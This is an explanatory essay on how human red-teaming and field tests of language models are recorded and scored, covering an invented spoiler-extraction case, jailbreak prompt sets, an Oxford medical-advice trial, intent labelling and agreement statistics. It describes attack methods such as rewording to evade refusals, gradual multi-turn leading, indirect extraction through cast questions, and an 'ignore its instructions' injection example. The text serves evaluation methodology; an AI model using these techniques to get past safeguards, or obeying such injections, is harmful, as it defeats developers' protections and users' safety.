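# How people's questions to language models are recorded and judged, and why evaluators' accounts differ

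## The people, the steps and the records in a human test of a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Most people encounter one as a chatbot such as ChatGPT. In a human test of a language model, a person converses with the program to learn something about it, such as whether it will give dangerous advice or how well it can plan a trip for a group that includes a wheelchair user. People then decide what the conversation showed, and they do not always agree. A tester may claim a success where a later reader of the same text sees a failure, and a report may describe the result in a way that matches neither judgment.

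Much of this testing is called red teaming, in which the tester plays the adversary. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace the practice from military war games, where a "red team" thought like the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan, through computer security to AI. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made it a regular part of their evaluations, and the European Union's AI Act brings it into regulation. Developers use the results to decide what to repair, and regulators and public institutes use them to decide how worried to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), in its August 2026 request for comments on a draft evaluation framework, also named business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. These readers never saw the conversations, so they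 depend on what somebody wrote down. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, argue that red teamers construct harm through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than simply discovering it, and that they rarely document those choices.

### The people

The organiser decides what the test is for, chooses the model and writes the instructions. A tester is anyone who talks to the model as part of the test. Red teamers are testers who try to make the model produce something it should not, while field testers use it for an ordinary task, as a normal user would. Testers can be hired strangers, specialists or the organiser's colleagues. For example, the research organisation NORC had five staff members from outside the project team red-team an AI health assistant for people who care for older adults.

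The tester usually talks to more than the bare model. The operator may have added a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the tester does not see. The system may also include content filters, a memory of earlier sessions, or tools such as web search. A blog post, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, sensibly demands that evaluators specify all of these components and record as a limitation any that the provider will not disclose.

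An annotator reads and labels a finished conversation without having taken part in it. Two annotators often read the same conversation, and if they disagree, an arbitrator may add a further rating after seeing their reasons. *STAR* (2024), a red-teaming study, used an arbitrator when the two ratings were two or more steps apart. Kappa, a family of statistics, measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. "Judge" is a broader term for any person or program that applies the success criterion, the rule that defines which answers count as a successful attack. The report's author then turns the labels into sentences and percentages, and may have read few of the conversations.

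### From the assignment to the published claim

A human test starts with instructions to the testers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them with human testers and the rest automated. Instructions ran from a single line to several hundred words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, and others did not define what counted as harmful. Some teams published the full text, some withheld it to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. At in-person events, testers also ask staff questions, and a report may leave out those exchanges even when it includes the full instructions.

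The tester then forms an aim, which becomes a stated intent when the tester tells the organiser about it, before or after the conversation. NIST collected something similar in the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), its programme for testing AI applications with people. Its questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had planned a strategy beforehand and, if so, what it was (NIST, 2025). They answered after the session, when they already knew how it had gone, and a person's memory of a plan may shift a little to fit the outcome.

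The tester then types a question and the model answers. Records nearly always keep this text, but they often omit drafts that the tester deleted and sessions that he or she abandoned and restarted. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and usually picks among them partly at random, with sampling settings controlling how freely it picks. The same question can therefore get a refusal and, five minutes later, a full answer. Anthropic made use of this variation in an early exercise, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), whose interface gave red teamers two chances per attempt to catch a harmful answer. If a transcript contains only one answer and omits the settings, a reader can't tell whether the model usually answers that way.

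The stored transcript is the text of the conversation, with or without those settings. ARIA keeps the dialogues together with the testers' questionnaires, according to Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. Its interface hides which application the tester is using, which makes comparison fairer but means that someone else has to record the application's name. Other organisers ask testers to write up their findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) says that red teamers usually do this in a specific format, which will probably need to expand as conversations get longer and involve outside tools. A form designed for findings may have no place to record the attacks that failed.

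The tester and the annotators then give separate verdicts. The tester's is the self-rating, which the ARIA questionnaire records as two numbers: how many attacks the red teamer tried and how many succeeded. Under the ARIA design, annotators train on the rules, pass a quality test and judge only the dialogue itself, without analysing what the user intended. The organiser does not tell them whether a dialogue came from a red teamer, a field tester or an automated script. If they cannot reach consensus on a case, ARIA keeps the differing answers instead of taking a majority vote. Forbidding guesses about intent makes sense because annotators guess differently. But the tester may then be judging whether the attack achieved its aim while the annotators judge whether the text breaks a rule.

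Red teamers usually summarise the verdicts as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. The same verdicts can give different rates depending on which is counted. If testers pursue ten goals with five attempts each, and eight attempts succeed, spread over four goals, the rate is 16 per cent by attempts (8 out of 50) and 40 per cent by goals (4 out of 10).

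Even when the unit is fixed, the success rate depends on the instructions testers receive. Feffer and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model wrote the attacks and another scored each answer on a ten-point scale, with six or more counting as a success. The success rate was 21.7 per cent when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. Other features of the texts that contained the examples might explain part of the gap, and no human testers took part. Comparing two success rates still requires both sets of instructions. Feffer and colleagues go further and call a success rate "uninterpretable" without its instructions, which is perhaps too strong, since a rate of 90 per cent would be alarming whatever the testers had read.

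The last step is the published claim, which typically gives readers a percentage, a few quoted exchanges and a sentence about the model. Readers cannot recover the assignment, the settings, the abandoned sessions or the disagreements unless the report includes them.

### What red teaming, field testing and capability elicitation can show

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which red teamers and field testers tested the same seven applications, submitted by five organisations. One task used television spoilers as a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. NIST told red teamers to try to get plot twists and endings out of the application, and told field testers to imagine that they wanted to learn about a series without having it spoilt. The same answer giving away an ending would therefore be a success for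 a red teamer but an unwanted spoiler for a field tester.

Red teaming is meant to show that someone looking for a failure can find it. It cannot show how often ordinary users run into the failure, because they are not looking for it. Field testing addresses that question. The *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* by Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) lists, among its questions, how often people in regular use meet information that contributes to good or bad effects. A field test with a few dozen people will probably miss a failure that affects one user in ten thousand, while a determined red teamer may find it in an afternoon.

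Capability elicitation has a different purpose, which is to find out how much a model can do at its best. Elicitation in general means prompting a model to bring out a particular answer, behaviour or ability. In capability elicitation, the tester helps the model by rephrasing the task, supplying examples or allowing another try. A clear success shows that the model has the ability, provided the tester did not supply the solution along with the help. A failure is harder to interpret, since a more skilful tester might have got further. ARIA includes a smaller check of this sort, called model testing, which uses scripted prompts to confirm that an application does what its maker claims. The draft plan states that this is not an exhaustive evaluation of capabilities.

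### Looking for examples and producing rates

Red teamers who are looking for examples need only one successful attack. They can drop an unpromising approach, try a promising one repeatedly and leave failures uncounted, and the developer still learns about a weakness it can repair. To measure how often attacks succeed, they have to define an attempt before the test begins, keep a record of every attempt and apply the same success criterion throughout.

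Organisers often want the same people to find examples of failures and to measure how often attacks succeed. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, a set of slides for volunteers, lists as measures both the number and types of vulnerabilities that testers identify and the success rate of attack attempts. The slides also advise red teamers to explore edge cases and to build up a series of prompts that gradually leads the application towards a violation. That is good advice for finding examples, but it makes the success rate ambiguous, because a violation reached after ten messages could count as one successful attempt or as nine failures and a success. Two testers who did exactly the same thing could therefore report success rates of 10% and 100%.

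### One invented conversation and four records of it

The following case is invented, including the television series. An organiser is testing an assistant that answers questions about *Lantern Street*, a detective drama with four seasons. The assistant must not reveal what happens after season two, and a red teamer, Ines, is assigned to make it break this rule. She writes on her form that she wants to learn whether the detective, Mara, survives.

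Ines opens a session and asks outright, and the assistant refuses. She closes the window and starts a second session, which she later submits. The software keeps only this one. She writes that she is making name cards for a party to watch the final episode, and asks which characters will need one. The assistant declines and offers to talk about the first two seasons. When Ines gets stuck, a passing staff member suggests asking about the actors. She asks who has been in the cast longest. The assistant replies that the actor who plays Mara's partner appears in all four seasons, while the actress who plays Mara left at the end of the third. Ines concludes that Mara dies, and ends the session.

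| Record | What its writer had to go on | Entry | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's questionnaire | Her aim, and the session she submitted | Two attacks tried, one successful | 1 of 2 attempts |
| First annotator's label | The transcript, with the rule taken to cover any clue to later events | Rule broken | 1 of 1 conversations |
| Second annotator's label | The transcript, with the rule taken to cover only events in the story | Rule not broken | 0 of 1 conversations |
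| Staff log | Everything that happened at the desk | Three attacks tried, one successful after a hint | 1 of 3 attempts |

Each record is defensible. Ines believes she got her answer. The first annotator can point out that the lead actress's departure gives away something about season three. The second can reply that this is a casting fact that any programme guide would print, and that Mara may just have moved to another city. If she did, Ines's self-rating is based on a wrong guess, but the first annotator's label is unaffected. Only the staff log includes the abandoned session and the hint.

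An arbitrator who reads both annotators' reasons may settle whether the assistant broke the rule, but not whether Ines made two attempts or three, or whether an attempt with help from staff belongs in the same count as one without. This hardly matters to an organiser who wants examples, because the developer can look into the weakness with questions about the cast either way. Someone who wants to report a rate has to decide how to count the attempts. A report could fairly say that a tester extracted a spoiler in two messages, following the first annotator's reading, or that the assistant protected the plot against direct and indirect questions, following the second's.

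## What the questioner means and what the questioner types

Ines, the red teamer in the invented case, disguised her aim because asking outright had failed. Other people unintentionally type something different from what they mean, because they misunderstand the assignment, don't know which details matter, or have already settled on an answer and ask only about that. An annotator who later reads what they typed has to guess the aim, unless the organiser asked testers to describe it, as Anthropic did in its 2022 exercise.

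### Vague assignments and 160 prompts filed as harmful

Some of the red-teaming instructions that Feffer and colleagues reviewed never defined harm. Testers then have to supply their own definition, which the organiser may never learn. If the assignment is only to "test political content", one tester might ask for a forged polling notice and another for help with a letter to a newspaper, and both would have done the job as they understood it. *STAR* dealt with this by generating a specific assignment for each tester.

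A prompt can miss its target even when the writer has a detailed policy to work from. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to compare jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals, usually by rewording the request. Chu's team took 16 kinds of forbidden use from the policies of Google, OpenAI and other large providers, and wrote ten prompts for each. They also sent the prompts to the models with no jailbreak to get a baseline.

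These plain prompts already counted as successful 31 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52 per cent of the time on Vicuna 7B, both models from 2023. In some categories, such as adult content, the baseline reached 80 to 94 per cent. Judging by the prompts, this is probably because many of them were harmless rather than because the models were very unsafe. Examples include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not violate the providers' policies on any reasonable reading.

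The political activities category looked especially bad for OpenAI because Chu's team had reported jailbreak success rates above 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite the company's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the policy text probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They found that answering one of the prompts would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two did not break it.

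Much of the trouble comes from the words "Can you" or "Could you", which begin eight of the ten prompts and may introduce either a request or a question about whether the model is able to do something. A campaigner who wanted a leaflet would name the candidate and the voters. The prompts include neither, so a model may reasonably treat them as questions about its abilities. One prompt is a request for campaign materials for various demographic groups, but it omits the word "political", and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request and responded with a request for details. Another is a request for talking points on a specific policy, but it doesn't specify one, and Llama 3 responded with talking points on single-payer healthcare.

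In the sample answers that Chu's team published, Llama 3 refused only one of the ten prompts, the one that clearly asked for a violation. A judge who counted everything except a refusal as a success would record a success rate of 90 per cent for this category, while a judge who counted only clear violations would record zero.

OpenAI's policy prohibited "facilitating" the forbidden activities as well as performing them, so another reader of the ten prompts who takes that word broadly could count most of the borderline ones as violations. The two prompts that fall outside the policy altogether and the question about dating apps still wouldn't count.

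A well-behaved model answers harmless prompts, and each of those answers counts as a successful attack. Suppose that 50 of the 160 prompts were harmless. A model that correctly answered those 50 and refused the other 110 would have an attack success rate of 31 per cent. It could lower the rate only by refusing questions it ought to answer, and a model that refused everything would score zero. When two models differ on such a set, the one with the higher rate may be more dangerous or just more helpful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined only the ten political prompts one by one, so their analysis does not give the total number of harmless prompts, and readers cannot correct the published rates by subtracting them.

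Pay could also widen the gap between a tester's aim and wording. If an organiser pays for each successful attack, testers have an incentive to find one prompt that works and resend it with a word or two changed. The form may state a new intent each time, but the tester's aim is another payment, and later variations teach the developer little. A flat fee removes the reason to repeat an attack but adds no reason to take care over it. This is only a prediction from the incentives, but anyone who reads many near-identical attacks should want to know how the organiser paid for them.

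### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Ordinary users have no policy to work from and usually don't want to trick the model. They often don't know enough to ask a good question, since a person who doesn't know which symptoms matter may not mention them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this problem in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

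Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. They chose from five options, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the team combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so that participants had to work out what mattered.

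Between August and October 2024 the team recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant received £2.25 and worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers accepted the second answer if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

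The team also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly. The table shows how the models did on their own, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when a participant asked the questions.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right action | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
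| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The chatbots could identify the problem nine times out of ten, but the final answers of the participants who used them were much worse. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5 per cent named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent chose the right action. The control group, who had a search engine, did about as well at choosing the right action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

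Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they were given the whole scenario, which suggests that participants had not passed on all the details the models needed. Participants then left out correct suggestions they had received. The published figures imply that this happened in about half of the conversations in which the model had mentioned a relevant condition. That estimate assumes that every correct final answer came from such a conversation, so the true share may be higher if some participants thought of the condition themselves.

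The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they chose among the models' suggestions hardly better than chance.

To find out what users had left out, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of the 16, users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions and sometimes unprompted. Several participants relied on closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One seems to have deliberately held back information to check the model's suggestions against it. An annotator who saw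 only that transcript could easily have mistaken the omission for carelessness.

The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario, and another recommended the Australian emergency number. In the most alarming pair of conversations, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story about the trial, reports that one user described the "worst headache ever" and the other a "terrible" headache. The first phrase may well have mattered, as it is close to the textbook description of such a bleed. But two conversations are not enough to determine whether the advice differed because of the wording or because of randomness in the model's answers. Thirty conversations are also too few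 to estimate how common any of these faults are.

### Objections to the trial, and newer models

In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating AI at Stanford University, pointed out that the participants were asking about made-up scenarios and might talk differently about their own health. This objection is fair, but it is hard to say whether people with real symptoms would do better or worse. Someone with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff, whereas participants had only the text. But someone with a real headache may also be frightened or in pain, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their trial left out urgency and stress. The control group worked from the same invented cases, so artificiality alone does not explain why it did better, unless made-up symptoms are harder to describe to a chatbot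 than to type into a search engine.

The models that scored 95 per cent on their own had read a complete description that doctors had written and checked. No patient writes like that, so the score used in the comparison reflects what an ideal questioner could get from the models.

OpenAI objected to the age of the models. A spokesperson told CNA that the company had since phased out the model in the trial and that its current ones were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. Bean and colleagues agree that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that the gains would necessarily reach users. Their doubt seems reasonable, because the 2024 models did not lack knowledge, and a newer model would help more by asking users for the missing facts.

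In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models do this. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, reassuring message and reveal the danger later. In one, the patient first writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only afterwards mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. In July 2026 they ran the cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that stood in for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 runs, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in reply to the vomiting message.

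When the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the models gave no early advice in any of the 12 runs. Even then, only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines in response to the first message about vomiting. The ChatGPT app, which the team tried separately, asked about major medical conditions, but at the bottom of a long reply that someone who is vomiting may not finish reading.

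These runs show that a fault like the one in the Oxford trial still occurs in models from 2026, but they don't measure how often it harms anyone. The researchers ran each case once per model and condition, and they call the work a demonstration. They also used scripted patients. Bean and colleagues had tried replacing their participants with a language model, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the people did. The simulated scores were unrelated to the human scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing an action. A program that plays a patient apparently does not leave out the same things as a person, so Hua and colleagues' scripts cannot replace a new trial with lay users.

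### Leading questions and unnoticed errors

The message about food poisoning omits the diabetes and also suggests a diagnosis, which the models in Hua and colleagues' runs largely went along with. But when the message sounded alarming, as "chest hurt" did, all three responded with emergency warnings and questions, with or without the extra instruction.

Somebody else's opinion, mentioned in a question, can lead a model in the same way. Hua and colleagues summarise an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. Some versions of a case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation shifted were 11.7 times as high with that remark, and most of the shifts were towards less urgent care. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the remark clearly raised the odds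 of a shift, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

Experts can also lead models to an answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined what happens when a clinician gives a model an opinion or argument, including whether the model echoes it and whether it changes its final diagnosis. As the title indicates, this input could steer the model towards good or bad advice. If a test question contains the suspected answer, the model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it could have reached that answer on its own.

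Lack of expertise also affects what a tester asks next, because a tester who can't see that an answer is wrong has no reason to challenge it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. With so few raters, this is weak evidence of which model is best, but it suggests that a lay tester would often accept a poor medical answer, leaving no sign of a problem in the transcript.

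### The same words with different aims

Some questions are ambiguous even when they are clearly written, because the words don't reveal the questioner's purpose. Someone who asks how to find the owner of a phone number may have missed a call from a hospital, or may be looking for a former partner who moved away to escape them. Researchers call such requests dual-use because the same answer can serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

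In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the questioner's aim from that of the topic. They built 115 sets of prompts, each around a single task. Each set has a benign version, a malicious version, a dual-use version that leaves the purpose open, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Language models wrote and filtered the prompts, and four people then checked them. A separate program scored the harm in each model's answer, so the prompt's label did not determine whether the answer was judged harmful.

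The four checkers approved all the intended benign and malicious labels and 97.8 per cent of the dual-use ones, with agreement of 0.95 or higher on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa. High agreement was easier to reach because the team had already thrown out prompts whose intent was unclear to the filtering model, and the checkers only had to confirm a proposed label. The figures show that one can write prompts with an obvious purpose, or an obviously open one, but not that people can tell what a real user wanted.

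Models often gave a safe answer to one version of a task and an unsafe answer to another. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe across a whole set of versions. Small changes in wording also switched answers to the dual-use prompts between safe and unsafe, even though the paraphrases preserved the meaning and the ambiguity. These results call for caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered the prompts and graded the answers, and was also one of the models tested.

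For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) took prompts from an existing collection, WildGuardMix, and kept those for which automatic classifiers gave uncertain results. Annotators read each prompt without seeing any answer to it, wrote a sentence describing what the user was trying to achieve, and then rated how harmful the prompt was. The resulting set has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, with 225 prompts read by more than one annotator.

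When judging whether a prompt was safe or harmful, annotators reached a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels matched the original ones in WildGuardMix for 72 per cent of the prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among prompts written to deceive. To compare the descriptions of intent, the team used a program that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. Descriptions by different people scored 0.62 on average, while those by the model Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 against the human ones. The 0.62 is hard to interpret because the score doesn't separate a difference in phrasing from a disagreement about what the user intended. Agreement would presumably have been higher on easier prompts. The annotators were inferring intent, and the people who wrote the prompts were not there to confirm it, so two annotators who agree may both be wrong.

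### Labelling the prompt and the answer separately

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well a prompt's label predicts harm in the answer. The researchers sent 6,000 prompts to seven fairly small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each prompt kept the label, malicious or benign, from its original dataset. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent. Across 41,944 pairs of prompt and answer, the two labels agreed 50.46 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.06.

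Two human annotators labelled the answers in a sample of 1,050 pairs so the team could check whether the automatic judge had caused the result.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: first human and second human | 92.57% | 0.664 |
| Answer: first human and Gemini | 95.43% | 0.825 |
| Answer: second human and Gemini | 92.57% | 0.667 |
| Prompt label and Gemini's label for the answer | 62.76% | 0.272 |
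| Prompt label and first human's label for the answer | 61.05% | 0.238 |
| Prompt label and second human's label for the answer | 57.43% | 0.170 |

The people and Gemini largely agreed with one another about the answers, but none of them agreed much with the labels on the prompts, so Gemini was evidently not the problem.

The labels on the prompts and the answers were related, despite a kappa of only 0.06. About 53 per cent of the prompts carried a malicious label, but only 3.66 per cent of the answers were harmful, so the two labels could not have agreed on more than about 51 per cent of the pairs, however closely they were connected. The published totals imply that around 97 per cent of the harmful answers came from prompts with a malicious label, while only about 7 per cent of the answers to such prompts were harmful. A benign label was therefore a good sign that the answer would be safe,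 though a malicious label was a poor predictor of harm.

The label "malicious" also meant different things across the source datasets. In one, it meant that the prompt asked for something harmful. In two others, it meant prompt injection, an attempt to override the model's standing instructions. Mishra and colleagues point out this difference, and by their counts the injection datasets supplied about five in six of the malicious labels. Someone who tells a model to ignore its instructions and write a poem has attempted an injection, but the poem is harmless. Part of the disagreement therefore arises because the two labels measure different things, though the study cannot show how large that part is.

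The variation between models is the finding that depends least on the prompt labels. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, 159 from exactly one, and only 18 from all seven. A list of prompts "that produce harmful answers" therefore depends partly on which model was tested.

The labels on the answers were also open to dispute. Two human annotators read the same 1,050 pairs. The first marked 161 answers as harmful and the second marked 103, but they agreed on nearly 93 per cent of the pairs.

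## How agreement between observers is measured

Mishra and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on 92.57 per cent of answers, and the counts behind that figure can be calculated. Both annotators marked 93 answers as harmful and both passed 879. Only the stricter annotator marked another 68, and only the more lenient one marked another 10. At least one of them saw harm in 171 answers, and they agreed on 93 of those, or 54 per cent. Both percentages are correct, so someone could quote the higher one to praise the labels or the lower one to criticise them.

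The 92.57 per cent is the percent agreement, written $p_o$ for "observed", which is the share of items that both annotators labelled the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the annotators are guessing. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the example of two raters who each answer "yes" to 90 per cent of items, independently of each other. They agree on 82 per cent of the items by chance, both answering "yes" to 81 per cent and "no" to 1 per cent.

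The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, meaning if each annotator gave the same share of "yes" labels but assigned them independently of the other. If one annotator says "yes" to a share $p_1$ of the items and the other to a share $p_2$, then $p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$. The numerator is the observed agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when annotators agree less often than expected by chance. In Mishra and colleagues' sample the shares were 0.153 and 0.098, so $p_e$ is 0.779 and kappa is 0.66, as published.

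### Common and rare harms

Suppose two annotators read 100 transcripts and decide whether each contains a harmful answer. The table shows possible results for two sets of transcripts, one where harm is common and one where it is rare.

| | Common harm | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 45 | 2 |
| Both say "no" | 45 | 88 |
| Only one annotator says "yes" | 5 each way | 5 each way |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
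| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When harm is common, each annotator says "yes" 50 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. When harm is rare, each says "yes" 7 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8698, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23.

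Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa, according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014). The other is that kappa can rise when raters differ more about how common something is. In two of the paper's tables, the raters agree on 60 per cent of items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says "yes" to 60 per cent of the items and the other to 70 per cent, and 0.26 when one says "yes" to 60 per cent and the other to 30 per cent.

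Kappa can be low for rare harms even when the annotators are as skilled as they are with common ones. Suppose two annotators each judge 95 per cent of harmful transcripts and 95 per cent of harmless ones correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The expected counts round to those in the common-harm column if half of the transcripts are harmful, and to those in the rare-harm column if only 2 in 100 are. In the rare-harm case, each annotator will probably catch both harmful transcripts but also wrongly flag about five of the 98 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten "harmful" labels are false alarms. A kappa of 0.23 therefore understates the annotators' skill, but it is a reasonable warning about their "harmful" labels.

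This also makes kappas from different studies hard to compare. A team that tests a well-defended model will see few successful attacks, and its annotators may get a lower kappa than equally careful annotators who read transcripts from a model that fails half the time.

In the extreme case, one annotator gives every item the same label. If the other gives that label to 98 of 100 items, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.98, so kappa is zero. Kappa was zero for this reason in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. Two annotators checked the output of an automated pipeline and judged most of it correct.

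Rare labels also make kappa imprecise. If the annotators had labelled as harmless the two transcripts they both called harmful in the rare-harm set, kappa for that set would have been −0.05 instead of 0.23. A standard large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.56 for the rare-harm set, compared with 0.68 to 0.92 for the common-harm set. The rare-harm interval is itself rough because there are so few positive cases. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) calls it essential to report such intervals.

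### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1 in the early 2000s. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

$$AC_1 = \frac{p_o - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the average of the two annotators' shares of "yes" labels. Gwet assumed that annotators are sure about some items and flip a coin for the rest. Two annotators agree half the time on an item where at least one of them flips a coin, so chance agreement, $\gamma$, is half the share of such items. Gwet approximated this unknown share by $4\pi(1-\pi)$, reasoning that an even split between "yes" and "no" may indicate guessing. In the rare-harm set, $\gamma$ is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.1302, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.1302) / (1 − 0.1302), or about 0.89.

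Supporters of AC1 argue that kappa attributes too much agreement to chance. In the rare-harm set, kappa's chance term is 0.87, as though the annotators had marked nearly all of the 88 harmless transcripts correctly by luck, but an annotator who reads a soup recipe and marks it harmless isn't guessing. Gwet holds that the chance term should never exceed 0.5, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that he co-wrote. In the study, four pairs of raters agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases for one personality disorder. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, while their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 wherever one label accounts for more than about 60 per cent of cases, which would include many sets of safety labels.

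Vach and Gerke object that $\gamma$ is really the probability that two independent raters with the same share of "yes" labels would disagree. In the rare-harm set it equals one minus kappa's chance term. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, even though lopsided labels make agreement more likely by chance. In their example, two raters each use the rarer label for 10 per cent of items, but never for the same item. They agree on 80 per cent of items, the lowest figure possible with those shares. Their kappa is −0.11 and their AC1 is 0.76.

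Changing the rare-harm set shows the same weakness. If the two transcripts that both annotators marked "yes" are changed to "no" for both, the annotators no longer agree on any harmful answer, yet AC1 rises slightly, from 0.885 to 0.890. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, partly because it stays high in tables like this one, but that is a drawback for someone looking for rare harms.

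*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compares two candidate programs for blocking controversial questions before they reached a company's chatbot. Of 7,795 test questions, 64 were flagged by both programs, 23 by only the first, and 988 by only the second. The programs agreed on 87 per cent of the questions, with a kappa of 0.09. AC1 would be 0.85 from the same counts. A company that read only the AC1 might have concluded that it could install either program, although the second blocks about twelve times as many questions as the first.

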